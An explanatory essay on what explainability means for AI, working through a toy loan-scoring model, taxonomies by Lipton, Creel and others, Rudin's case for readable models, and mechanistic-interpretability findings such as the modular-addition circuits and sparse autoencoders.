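# What "explainability" means for AI: structure, training, single predictions and causal explanation

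## What do people ask for when they ask for explainable AI?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of AI research that tries to make the behaviour of AI systems understandable to people. Interest in it goes back at least to the expert systems of the 1970s, and revived when AI systems came to depend on numbers computed from data. Engineers want to find out why a system fails, a borrower who was refused a loan wants to know what counted against them, and lawmakers have begun to demand explanations too. Researchers have never agreed on a vocabulary. Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, list 17 terms in common use, from "explainability" and "transparency" to "sensemaking", and find that researchers often use them interchangeably or define one in terms of another.

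People ask for at least four different things when they ask for explainable AI. They may want to know how a model works, how training made it that way, what drove one particular output, or whether its behaviour follows causes and effects that they can state in their own terms. Answering one of these questions can leave the others unanswered, and a very small model is enough to show this.

### A model with three numbers

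Suppose a bank scores loan applicants with this formula:

score = max(0, w1·income + w2·job + b)

Here "income" and "job" are scaled scores for an applicant's income and time in the current job. The formula multiplies each score by a weight, adds the two results and a constant b, and replaces any negative total with zero. This sequence of calculations, fixed before learning begins, is the model's architecture. The numbers w1, w2 and b are its parameters, which many people call weights. In this scorer, w1 = 1, w2 = 1 and b = -1.

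Applicant A has an income score of 2 and a job score of 1, so A gets 2 + 1 - 1 = 2. Applicant B has 1 on both and gets 1. Someone with 0.25 on both would total -0.5 and so get 0. Totals like these, which the model computes while processing an input, are called activations, and the final score is the model's prediction. The scorer is a neural network with a single unit. Larger networks have many such units arranged in layers, and each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs.

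Training sets the parameters. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, describes supervised learning, the usual method. Researchers sample a dataset from some part of the world, with each input paired with the correct output. For the bank, the data would be records of past borrowers. An optimisation procedure then adjusts the parameters until the model's outputs come close to the correct ones. The researchers keep some of the data back to test the model on cases it wasn't trained on. The usual optimisation procedure is gradient descent, which works out whether a small increase or decrease in each parameter would reduce the error, makes that small change, and repeats.

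A machine-learning system therefore involves at least two algorithms, as Creel points out in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020). The learning algorithm changes the parameters during training. The learned algorithm is the procedure the finished model carries out on each new input. The scorer's learned algorithm adds the two scores, subtracts one, and gives zero if the result is negative. Someone can understand one algorithm without understanding the other. With deep networks, Creel notes, people understand how the learning algorithm works but cannot say how the learned algorithm arrives at a classification.

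### Four questions for the scorer

Put to the bank's model, the four requests become:

1. What does the scorer compute?
2. How did its three numbers come to be 1, 1 and -1?
3. Why did applicant A get a 2?
4. Is "financially stable people score higher" a true causal statement about the scorer?

Saying what the scorer computes means stating a procedure that a person could follow to get the same output for any applicant. That takes one line here, but the procedure for a large network may be very long, and a useful answer has to compress it accurately.

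The question about the three numbers is about how they were learned. A good answer would describe the borrowers' records, the parameters' starting values and the learning algorithm, and it would support claims about what numbers other records would have produced. We can't recover this history from the finished scorer, because an engineer could have produced the same model by typing in 1, 1 and -1 by hand.

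We can explain A's score trivially by doing the sum, but people who ask why A got a 2 usually have a comparison in mind, and Räz shows how much the right answer depends on it. A got 2 rather than B's 1 because of income. The two applicants match on job, A's income score is one point higher, and the scorer multiplies income by 1. If B asks what it would take to get a 2, the answer is one more point, on income or job or split between them. It is harder to explain why A got 2 rather than 0, since both inputs and the constant contributed, and attribution methods exist to divide the credit among them.

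The statement about financially stable people is different because the scorer has no input by that name. Before testing it, someone has to decide which quantity in the model represents financial stability. If they choose the sum of income and job, the test is an intervention that raises this sum to see whether the score goes up. Raising it from 2 to 3 moves the score from 1 to 2, but raising it from 0.4 to 0.8 changes nothing because the total stays below zero. So the statement holds for applicants whose income and job values add up to at least one, and can fail below that. Anyone who took "stability" to mean time in the job alone would be testing a different claim. In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez separates the cause of a model's prediction from causes in the world. Even if the statement is true of the scorer, it doesn't show whether stability makes people repay their loans.

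### Earlier ways of dividing the subject

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) argued that "interpretability" had no agreed meaning and covered several distinct ideas. The paper mainly distinguishes transparency, which is some understanding of how the model works, from post-hoc explanation, which is information drawn from a trained model that need not reveal its mechanism.

Lipton then divided transparency into three kinds. A model is simulatable if a person can use its parameters to work through every calculation from input to output in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. Algorithmic transparency concerns the learning algorithm. One can prove that training a linear model will reach a unique solution, but Lipton saw no comparable guarantee for deep networks.

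The bank's scorer is simulatable, and it is decomposable as long as the reader understands what the scaled scores mean. But its algorithmic transparency is already in doubt, because training can fail. If the starting parameters put every past borrower's total below zero, small changes to the parameters don't alter any score, so the gradient is zero and gradient descent never changes the parameters.

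These definitions count against the common belief that some types of model are interpretable by nature. Lipton observed that a deep decision tree or an unwieldy list of rules can be less transparent than a compact neural network. The weights of a linear model can also mislead. For example, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age or immune deficiency.

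Post-hoc explanations include verbal justifications, pictures of what a network responds to, similar past cases, and descriptions of what affects the output for inputs close to a given one. People explain their own decisions in much the same way, which Lipton thought should worry researchers. Crediting admissions decisions to an applicant's "leadership" has often disguised racial or gender discrimination, and a method tuned to please its audience could produce explanations that are just as plausible and misleading.

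Creel starts from scientific computing in general and distinguishes three kinds of transparency. Functional transparency means knowing which algorithm a system carries out, structural transparency means knowing how the code implements that algorithm, and run transparency means knowing how the program ran on a particular occasion, with particular hardware and data. Each can be present without the others. Cosmologists knew what two standard software packages were supposed to calculate, but they discovered coding errors only by comparing the results. On telescopes carried by balloons, cosmic rays flip bits in the stored data, and reading the code would not reveal this fault.

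Neither scheme matches the four requests exactly:

| Request | Lipton | Creel | Where the fit fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does it compute? | Simulatability, decomposability | Functional (learned algorithm), structural | Being able to trace one prediction is not the same as grasping the whole model |
| How did its numbers come about? | Algorithmic transparency | Functional (learning algorithm), run (training data) | A proof that training converges does not say which records led to these numbers |
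| Why did A get a 2? | Post-hoc, local explanation | Run, sometimes functional | Run transparency also takes in hardware faults |
| Is the statement about stability causally true of it? | None; decomposability comes nearest | None | An intuitive label for a part is not a test of cause and effect |

Some of the mismatch comes from how Creel classifies particular methods. Creel counts LIME, a program that fits a simple formula to a model's outputs around one input, as a gain in functional transparency, although it explains a single prediction. Creel counts pictures that Google researchers generated from an image classifier towards run transparency, because they exposed a quirk in the training data. The pictures of dumbbells included arms, probably because the training photographs so often showed someone lifting the dumbbells.

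The categories in these schemes also do not match one to one. Creel combines Lipton's simulatability and decomposability into structural transparency. Sokol and Flach compare Lipton's categories with the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels for analysing vision (the problem to be solved, the algorithm and the physical hardware), and they put simulatability at the hardware level. Creel also uses Marr's levels, but likens run transparency to the hardware level.

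Räz suggests avoiding the filing problem by stating each time both what needs explaining and which parts of the machine-learning process explain it. An explanation of A's score that uses only the formula then differs in kind from one that also uses the training. Separating what needs explaining from what explains it is useful in practice because a borrower with no interest in the parameters themselves may still need an explanation that uses them.

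### One account of explanation, four or none

Philosophers of science have debated explanation since the 1940s. *What is Interpretability?* (Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, 2020) argues that four standard accounts from that debate already apply to neural networks. On these accounts, explaining something means deducing it from laws and particular facts, inferring it from a statistical law, tracing the causal processes and interactions behind it, or describing the parts and activities of the mechanism that produces it.

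Erasmus and colleagues use the example of an 18-layer network that sorts mammograms by tissue density. To explain one classification by deduction, you state every weight and connection, the rule that an image goes to the most probable class, and the numbers that encode the image, and the classification follows from these. For the bank's scorer, the same deduction takes one line: the formula, with an income of 2 and a job score of 1, entails a score of 2. The statistical account is suited to explaining facts such as why the network agreed with expert assessments on 77 per cent of test images, and that explanation would cite the training procedure and the data. Erasmus and colleagues argue that more complexity makes a deduction longer, but it remains a deduction. They argue that complexity instead makes the explanation harder to understand, and understanding depends on the person. They use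 the word "interpretation" only for turning one explanation into another that is easier to understand.

Páez replies that none of the four accounts fits. A list of weights is a set of particular facts about one artefact, not a general law. Talk of signals passing between units is only an analogy, since the process is arithmetic. The statistical account explains an accuracy rate instead of a single classification. And all four accounts were made for single events, so they don't help someone who wants the whole model explained.

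Of these objections, the complaint about the accuracy rate seems right. The argument about laws is weaker, because the scorer's formula covers every possible applicant, and elsewhere in the same chapter Páez likens a model, with its infinitely many pairs of inputs and outputs, to a law of nature. The weakest objection is that nobody can verify which parameters a deep network is using because many settings would predict equally well. Anyone who has the network's file can read the parameters in it. That many settings may fit the same data matters a great deal for a different question, which is how training arrived at one of them.

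Páez would rather drop the word "explanation" and aim for understanding. People show that they understand a model by what they can do with it, such as saying what it would have output for a different input, repairing it, or even manipulating it. A simplified stand-in, such as a short list of rules, can help with this even if it isn't strictly true of the original model. Researchers can test whether it does. In an experiment by van der Waa and colleagues (2021), which Páez cites, people who saw rules became better at identifying the decisive factor in a system's advice, but no better at predicting its advice in new situations.

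Both sides accept that a full list of weights would not help most people understand a model, so they disagree less in practice than they seem to. Räz adds that we should not wait for the debate to be settled, because philosophy of science has no agreed theory of explanation, and showing that something fits one candidate theory does not show that it is a good explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, still defend causal explanation for research into what happens inside a network. They hold that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract, and that how well an explanation fits a model is well defined.

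Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, holds that there are several kinds of explanation and that none can replace another. Diagnostic explanations identify what inside a model led to a particular output, for example that income put A ahead of B. Expectation explanations describe the model's general regularities, for example that the scorer never lowers a score when income rises. Explication explanations put such findings in a form that a particular person can follow. Role explanations justify using the model in its social setting. Studying the scorer's three parameters cannot show a bank whether it should leave lending to a formula. Yao compares the inside of a model to an aircraft's flight recorder, which investigators need, though a crash report must also cover the crew, the maintenance and the rules governing both.

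That pluralism fits the scorer better than either rival position. The deduction that Erasmus and colleagues describe explains why A got a 2, but not where the 1, 1 and -1 came from.

### Explainable, interpretable, transparent

Lipton advised defining interpretability before making any claim about it. Here, a model is *transparent* to the extent that people can inspect its architecture and parameters and follow the arithmetic. It is *interpretable* to the extent that they can also explain what its parts and steps mean, well enough to predict its output on new inputs. A network with a billion published weights is transparent in this sense but may be barely interpretable.

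*Explainable* always refers to one of the four questions. A model is explainable in that respect if someone can answer the question faithfully. A faithful answer reports what actually produced the result, whether or not it sounds plausible. A bank that had lost its training records could still explain every score its model gives, but it could not explain how training produced the model's three numbers.

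## What does a model's published structure explain?

Anyone who has the bank's formula and its three numbers fully understands what the scorer computes. A company could disclose just as much about a language model by publishing its architecture, its code and all of its billions of weights. Anyone with enough computing power could then run the model on any input, read every activation, or change a weight and see the effect. But hardly anyone would understand the model better just from having this information.

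Lillicrap and Kording (2019), who build neural networks, write in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. Yet neither they nor anyone they knew felt able to say how the trained network tells a cat from a dog.

### Why disclosure falls short

The sociologist Jenna Burrell (2016) traced the opacity of algorithms to three sources, which *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) summarises. Companies and states keep systems secret, most people can't read code, and mathematical optimisation in many dimensions doesn't match reasoning on a human scale. Training will use any combination of thousands of inputs that reduces the error, whether or not people have a word for that combination.

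Burrell separated three sources of opacity because they need different remedies. Publishing the weights ends the secrecy, and a hired engineer can read the code for people who lack the technical skill, but neither removes the mismatch between how the model computes and how people reason.

Lillicrap and Kording explain the mismatch by how far a model can be compressed. Noughts and crosses allows 255,168 different games, yet a player can avoid ever losing by following three rules. People have long tried to write rules for Go, but nobody has found a comparably short set. At the time, researchers could not readily shrink networks for a standard image-recognition test below about 100,000 parameters, and even the shrunken versions were not readable. Most of what such a network contains comes from particular facts about the world, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that children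 and clowns often hold them. No short formula implies these facts, so a short description of the network has to leave most of them out. Lillicrap and Kording allowed that someone might find an intermediate language for describing trained networks, and looking for one has since become a research field.

Søgaard (2024), in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, asks which properties of these networks are enough to make them opaque. A network is inference-opaque if experts who inspect it can't say why, in general, it gives the outputs it does. It is training-opaque if they can't say how the training data led to its parameters. Søgaard considers five properties:

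- Networks are large.
- They compute with continuous numbers.
- Their outputs don't follow straight lines.
- Their internal units have no assigned meaning.
- They learn from small batches of data, in an order that affects the result.

One can test whether a property makes a model opaque by adding only that property to a small model that people find transparent, such as a short decision tree.

Most of the properties don't make a model hard to understand. Simple tax systems have thresholds, so they don't follow a straight line, but people can still understand them. Mass is a convenient stand-in for volume times density, much as an internal unit stands in for a mixture of inputs. But nobody can follow a decision tree with a million nested conditions. Søgaard concludes that size is sufficient for inference-opacity, and that order-sensitive training is sufficient for training-opacity, even in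 a network with two parameters. The bank's scorer fits this analysis well because it is easy to understand even though it uses continuous numbers and bends at zero.

Søgaard also proposes, as a bold hypothesis, that no small model is inference-opaque. The forum post *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* gives a reason for caution, arguing that much of what makes a small model understandable is its labels, although the mathematics doesn't depend on them. If the bank replaced "income" and "job" with random strings, the scorer would produce the same scores, but nobody could tell what it was about. A commenter replied that five unlabelled parameters are still easier to understand than 5,000. That seems right about the arithmetic, which is all that Søgaard's definition requires, but a borrower also needs to know what the scaled inputs mean.

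### Models built to be readable

If size is the main obstacle, engineers can try to keep the model small in several ways. A decision tree is a series of questions, each depending on the last answer. A rule list is a chain of "if" and "else if" statements. A sparse linear score adds up points for a handful of facts. One such score for predicting arrest within three years of release from prison has five items, including one point for being aged 18 to 24 and minus one for being 40 or over. A total of -1 means a risk of 11.9 per cent, and 4 means 95.3 per cent.

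Additive models are more flexible. For the bank, one would have the form

total = f1(income) + f2(job) + b

where f1 and f2 can be curves of any shape. A loan officer can plot each curve and see, for instance, that time in a job stops mattering after ten years. Some additive models also include terms for pairs of inputs, which an engineer can draw as contour maps.

None of these forms guarantees readability. Lipton objects that a deep tree or a long rule list can be harder to read than a compact network. For example, a full tree with 20 yes-or-no questions per applicant has 2^20, or just over a million, endpoints. A person can trace one applicant through it in a minute but can't take in the whole tree. Lipton therefore suggests two versions of simulatability, one based on the size of the model and the other on the work needed for a single prediction.

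For some purposes, the second version is enough. A lender might refuse anyone who meets at least one of several hundred conditions, such as "at least four bad past trades". Each refused applicant needs to see only one condition they met. Explaining an approval is harder because it means showing that the applicant met none of the conditions.

### Making "more interpretable" exact

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) formally defines the intuition that some classes of models are more interpretable than others. The definition is based on how much computation it takes, in the worst case, to answer a fixed question about a model's prediction. One class of models is more interpretable than another, with respect to that question, if answering it for the first class of models falls in a strictly easier complexity class than answering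 it for the second.

Their models take yes-or-no inputs and give a yes-or-no output. Imagine a bank that asks whether an applicant has a steady income, a year in the job and a clean payment record, and approves anyone with at least two yeses. Barceló and colleagues study four questions:

- **Minimum change.** What is the smallest number of answers that would have to change to reverse the decision? For an applicant with three yeses it is two.
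- **Minimum sufficient reason.** What is the smallest set of answers that settles the decision, whatever the others are? For the same applicant, any two yeses will do.
- **Checking a reason.** Does a given set of answers settle the decision? A steady income alone does not.
- **Counting completions.** If only some answers are known, how many ways of filling in the rest lead to approval? With a steady income and the other two answers open, it is three out of four.

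These are trivial with three inputs, but the difficulty grows very differently for different models:

| Question | Decision trees | Linear classifiers | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Minimum sufficient reason | NP-complete | Polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Checking a reason | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
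| Counting completions | Polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

"Polynomial time" means that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size, and computer scientists treat such problems as tractable. For the other entries, no known method runs in polynomial time on every model, and most researchers believe that none exists. Σ₂ᵖ is a class believed to be harder than NP, and #P is the counterpart of NP for counting problems.

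In a linear classifier, it is easy to find the fewest input changes that would alter a decision, because each input acts separately. A program can rank the inputs by how strongly each supports the current decision and reverse them in that order until the decision changes. In a neural network, inputs interact through the internal units, so the best pair to change may include neither of the two inputs that have the most effect when changed alone.

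The results support the common belief that trees and linear models are more interpretable than networks, except that exact counting is as hard for linear classifiers as for networks. Even for counting, a fast approximation exists only for the linear classifiers. The results give no overall ranking of trees against linear classifiers. Under a further unproved assumption, and with limits on the precision of the weights, six-layer networks are more interpretable than 36-layer ones for the minimum-change question.

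This does not answer Lipton's objection, because the definition measures a computer's work relative to the size of the model, so a tree with a million endpoints still counts as easy. The results do limit explanation software, since no program can quickly find exact minimum changes for every network unless P equals NP. Søgaard notes that engineers can generally translate networks into decision trees, but the translation cannot always be fast for the networks in the table unless P equals NP, because a fast translation would make the minimum-change question easy for them too.

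### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that organisations should use a readable model for decisions that can seriously affect someone's life, instead of explaining an opaque one afterwards. A separate explanation must sometimes give a different result from the model it describes, because if the two always matched, the organisation could use the explanation and discard the model. A readable model needs no separate explanation because people can read exactly how it makes its predictions.

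The usual reply is that readable models predict less well. Rudin calls this a myth for tabular data, meaning data arranged in rows and columns, when the columns are meaningful quantities such as age or debt. The best-known example concerns COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It takes more than 130 factors. On data from Broward County, Florida, a rule list performed about as well with three rules:

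1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.

For everyone else, the list predicts no arrest. A program called CORELS found these rules by minimising

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

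With λ at 0.01, the program adds a rule only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Finding the best list is computationally hard in general, but CORELS solved this case in under a minute.

The COMPAS example is good evidence for short models but weaker evidence about their accuracy. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, so matching it doesn't show that three rules can match the best machine learning. Rudin's credit example is better evidence about accuracy. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest and asked entrants to build a black box that predicted loan defaults, then explain it. A team that included Rudin entered a readable additive model instead and won a prize. Rudin reports that readable models did no worse on the contest's data.

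Rudin also offers a general reason to expect such results. The *Rashomon set* for some data is the set of all models that are nearly as accurate as the best one. Real data are finite and noisy, so this set is often large, and a large set probably contains a simple model. For example, a scorer with weights of 1.1 and 0.9 might predict repayment about as well as one with weights of 1 and 1, in which case the bank can use the round numbers. An accurate, readable model is therefore likely to exist, but this isn't guaranteed for any particular dataset.

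Rudin suggests two possible rules. The stronger would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate readable model exists. The weaker would only require organisations that introduce a black box to report the accuracy of readable models on the same task.

### What readability costs in accuracy

Recent comparisons support Rudin's claim about tables, but only for some readable models. The strongest of these is the explainable boosting machine (EBM), an additive model whose curves a program builds up in many small steps. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) reports average scores on 24 real-world datasets of 0.9080 for EBM and 0.9094 for LightGBM, a popular program that combines many decision trees. The score is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. In *Selecting Feature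 Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026), EBM beat XGBoost, a program similar to LightGBM, on a collection of regression datasets, where the task is to predict a number.

But EBM can be hard to read. Its average complexity on those 24 datasets was 2,278 by the first study's measure, and Koike (2026) argues in *BAM* that its contour plots are often too irregular for practitioners to interpret or to check against what they know. Koike's alternative restricts each pair of inputs to one smooth bump and is nearly as accurate as the irregular models on six benchmarks. In the 40-dataset comparison that included those 24, the more compact models trailed the leaders by 0.6 to 1.4 percentage points on average.

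Simpler models can lose much more performance. In *XNNTab* (2025), logistic regression, a standard linear method, scored 0.782 on one dataset against 0.815 for XGBoost. On another, it scored 0.476 against XGBoost's 0.942, while a decision tree scored 0.844. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets and found no stable ranking among them for classification, so an engineer can't know in advance which one to use.

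Opaque models have also improved. Tabular foundation models are large networks trained in advance for use on new tables. According to *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), they and automated systems that tune and combine many models hold the top ten places on TabArena, a public leaderboard. Matching LightGBM therefore no longer means matching the best available model. When *TabArena* (2025) introduced the leaderboard, the best linear entry already trailed the leader by 919 to 1,569 on a rating scale like the one used for chess players.

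Leaderboards keep the data fixed, so they don't capture one advantage of readable models. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent on a given dataset. The larger gains came from reading the models, spotting errors in the data and correcting them. This evidence best fits Rudin's weaker rule, because a bank can learn how much accuracy, if any, it would lose with a readable model only by testing such models on its own loans.

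### Images and language

The case is much weaker for images and text. A short list of important pixels explains nothing, since a pixel has no meaning alone, and Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains in accuracy here. Rudin proposes a network that compares parts of a photograph with parts of its training images. It labels a bird a clay-coloured sparrow because the head and throat resemble those of known sparrows, and it actually computes the label by adding up these similarities. Such networks have been about as accurate as the networks they were adapted from. But an ordinary deep network still computes the similarities, so only the last step is readable. Concept bottleneck models take a similar approach, basing their predictions on named concepts.

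Rudin gives no comparable example for language, and Lillicrap and Kording's point about balloons suggests why a readable language model would be hard to build. A model that can discuss almost anything has to store an enormous number of unrelated facts. Lipton warned that some arguments against black boxes would rule out any system that matched or surpassed people on complex tasks. Rudin's stronger rule avoids this because it bans a black box only where a readable model does as well. The rule therefore still allows large language models, and anyone who wants to know what they compute has to reverse-engineer the trained weights or train networks in which most weights are zero.

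## Can the algorithm a network learned be read from its weights?

Researchers have read the learned algorithm from the weights of some small networks. The best-known case is a network that learned to add. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and then worked out from its weights how it arrived at its answers. Researchers call this kind of reverse engineering mechanistic interpretability.

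The task was addition modulo 113, in which totals wrap round to 0 after 112. So 100 + 20 gives 7, much as three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. The network takes two numbers, a and b, computes a score for every possible answer from 0 to 112, and gives the answer with the highest score. It receives each number as one of 113 unrelated symbols, so the input doesn't indicate how large the number is. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs.

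### Addition by rotation

The trained network turns addition into rotation, in four steps:

1. It places each number on a circle. The number a goes to the angle w·a, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number. The network stores this position as cos(wa) and sin(wa).
2. It adds the two angles by means of two identities from school trigonometry: cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) - sin(wa)·sin(wb), and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb).
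3. For each candidate answer c, it turns back by the angle w·c, which gives cos(w(a+b-c)). This equals 1 if c is the right answer and is lower otherwise.
4. It does all this for five values of k and adds up the results.

The wrapping happens automatically, because moving 113 places round the circle leads back to the start. The fourth step is needed because a single value of k gives some wrong answers nearly the maximum score. At k = 14, an answer that is too low by 8 scores 0.998 out of a possible 1. The network uses k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and if these counted equally, the same wrong answer would score 1.4 out of a possible 5.

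Each step happens in an identifiable part of the network. A table of learned numbers puts a and b on the circles. Two layers then combine the angles: an attention layer, which moves information between positions in the input, and an MLP layer of 512 neurons, each much like the bank's scorer. The output weights carry out the remaining steps.

### How they checked it

Nanda and colleagues tested the circle explanation by looking for evidence of it in several parts of the network. The table of learned numbers could have used 56 different frequencies (values of k), but only six had any appreciable size, and the later layers made significant use of only five of those. The weights from the neurons to the output almost exactly matched sines and cosines at the same five frequencies.

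Nanda and colleagues then replaced parts of the network with their own formulas. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a simple expression in sines and cosines at one frequency. Substituting that expression for these neurons' real activations raised the network's error by only 3 per cent, from an extremely low level, and did not change its accuracy.

The most convincing evidence came from deleting components. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores made the error much larger, while removing everything except the five reduced the error by 70 per cent. The neurons' activations carry the sines and cosines along ten directions, two for each frequency. Without those directions, the network did worse than random guessing. The account is incomplete, since 79 neurons don't fit the simple expression well and the formula for the final scores leaves 5 per cent of their variation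 unexplained. But it is faithful in the sense that matters here, because the network keeps working when the formula replaces its parts.

Knowing the algorithm also let them see when it appeared. The network got all its training pairs right early on but failed on other pairs until about 10,000 passes through the data, when its accuracy on them shot up. Researchers call such a delayed jump grokking. By measuring how much each checkpoint relied on the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues found three phases:

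- **Memorisation**, up to pass 1,400. The network learned the training pairs by heart and made no use of the five frequencies.
- **Circuit formation**, up to pass 9,400. The rotation algorithm gradually took over on the training pairs, although results on other pairs barely moved.
- **Cleanup**, up to pass 14,000. The memorised answers faded, and accuracy on new pairs jumped.

The network had built most of the mechanism behind the sudden improvement before the improvement occurred, which nobody could have detected from test scores alone.

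### The same task, another algorithm

Networks trained on this task can learn different algorithms. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks on addition modulo 59. A standard transformer used the rotation algorithm, which they call the Clock, while a version whose attention layer could not adapt to the input used a different one, which they call the Pizza.

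The Pizza algorithm also starts by placing a and b on a circle, but then takes the point halfway between them. For any given total, these midpoints all lie on one line through the centre. The network therefore only has to find which line the midpoint is closest to, which is like finding the pair of opposite pizza slices that contains it. The Pizza needs only absolute values, whereas the Clock has to multiply its inputs together, which ordinary attention makes possible. Units like the bank's scorer produce absolute values easily, since |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, -x).

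Averaging has a weakness. If a and b sit on opposite sides of the circle, their midpoint falls near the centre, where all the slices meet. The Pizza's score for an answer c is

|cos(w(a-b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b-c))

and the Clock's is the same without the first factor. That factor shrinks to almost nothing for opposite pairs. The network copes by using several circles, because a pair that is opposite on one is usually not opposite on another. With one circle the Pizza network got 32.8 per cent of pairs right, and with three it got 91.4 per cent.

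Zhong and colleagues used these formulas to decide what to test. In the Pizza network, the score of a correct answer should depend on the difference between a and b, and it did. A small shift in a's position should also have the same effect as a small shift in b's, because only the average of the two positions matters. On a scale where 100 per cent means identical effects, the Pizza network reached 99 per cent and the Clock network 33 per cent.

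With one circle isolated, the Pizza formula accounted for 99 per cent of the variation in the Pizza network's scores, but the Clock formula still accounted for 75 per cent. A researcher who knew only about the Clock could have reported a fairly good fit for an algorithm that the network does not use.

The same ambiguity exists for the bank. A program could compute

score = total - min(total, 1)

where "total" is income plus job. It would give every applicant the same score as the original formula by a different route, so no list of scores could reveal which of the two the bank was running. Some of the addition networks used neither Clock nor Pizza, and others ran several imperfect Pizzas side by side. Changing a network's width or the strength of its attention could switch it abruptly from one algorithm to the other. An explanation obtained from one network's weights therefore can't simply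 be carried over to the next network, even if both learned from the same data.

### Why language models are harder

The addition network has only about 227,000 parameters and does one task with known correct answers, but Nanda and colleagues still needed a great deal of manual work to work out its algorithm. A language model has billions of parameters and does many tasks, and its neurons don't seem to have neatly separate functions.

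The standard example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, that responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and others described it in 2020. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic because it has several meanings. If most neurons were like this, researchers could learn little from a list of active neurons about what the network was computing.

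The leading explanation has been superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction across many neurons instead of its own neuron. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, a blog post for lay readers, shows how two neurons can hold five concepts. Treat the two activations as coordinates on a map and draw five arrows from the centre, 72 degrees apart. If only "dog" is active, measuring along the dog arrow gives 1 and along either neighbouring arrow gives 0.31, which a threshold can filter out. But suppose "apple" lies between "dog" and "heart". When dog and heart are both active, measuring along the apple arrow gives 0.62 and along the dog arrow only 0.19, so the network would wrongly detect "apple". The arrangement therefore works only if concepts rarely occur together, which is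 true of most concepts.

*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes superposition, where a network represents more features than it has neurons, from polysemanticity, where one neuron takes part in several features. Superposition forces some neurons to be polysemantic, but neurons can be polysemantic without it. For example, two neurons can represent just two features, with each feature's direction combining both neurons. Finding a polysemantic neuron therefore doesn't show that the network has more features than neurons.

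### Sparse autoencoders

If features are directions, researchers need a way to find them. From about 2023 their main tool was the sparse autoencoder, a second network that they train on the activations of the first. It takes a list x of activations from one layer and computes

f = max(0, E·x + e)

x̂ = D·f + d

Here E and D are tables of weights, e and d are lists of constants, and f is much longer than x. Training minimises

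‖x - x̂‖² + λ · (sum of the entries of f)

The first term is the error in reconstructing x. The second pushes most entries of f to zero, and the constant λ sets how strongly. As a result, each input has only a few active features, and D gives each feature's direction in the space of the original activations. A person or another language model then names each feature by reading the passages that activate it most strongly and guessing what they have in common.

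In 2024 Anthropic applied the method to its model Claude Sonnet. Axios' *Anthropic scientists map a language model's brain* (2024) lists features for San Francisco, lithium, immunology and function calls in computer code. The feature for the Golden Gate Bridge was close to features for Alcatraz and the 1906 earthquake. The researchers could turn features up or down. When they turned up the bridge feature, Claude mentioned the bridge in unrelated answers, which is evidence that the feature affects the output and doesn't merely accompany certain topics. The researchers found millions of features, but these were only a fraction of the model's, and they warned that finding all of them might take more computing power than training the model did.

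A sparse autoencoder also leaves the difference between x and x̂ unexplained, and the model uses what is missing. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing x with x̂ at a single layer usually made a language model only about as good at predicting text as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power.

The features also turned out to be less clear-cut than they first seemed. According to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, published in September 2026, different teams got different maps of the same model. A feature labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, and sometimes to unrelated text. For practical jobs such as detecting lies, the maps generally did no better than simpler methods. The usual summary scores can't reliably separate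 features that reflect learned computation from features that an autoencoder would also find in a network with random weights.

### Tracing one answer

To get from a list of features to an algorithm, researchers need to find circuits, which means working out how features in one layer produce features in the next. Sparse autoencoders make this difficult. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explain in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that each feature typically combines a very large number of neurons, each of which transforms its input nonlinearly, so the circuits are too big to study. Their alternative, the transcoder, learns to imitate a whole MLP layer. It predicts the layer's output from its input with only a few features active at a time, which makes the effect of one feature on a later one easy to calculate.

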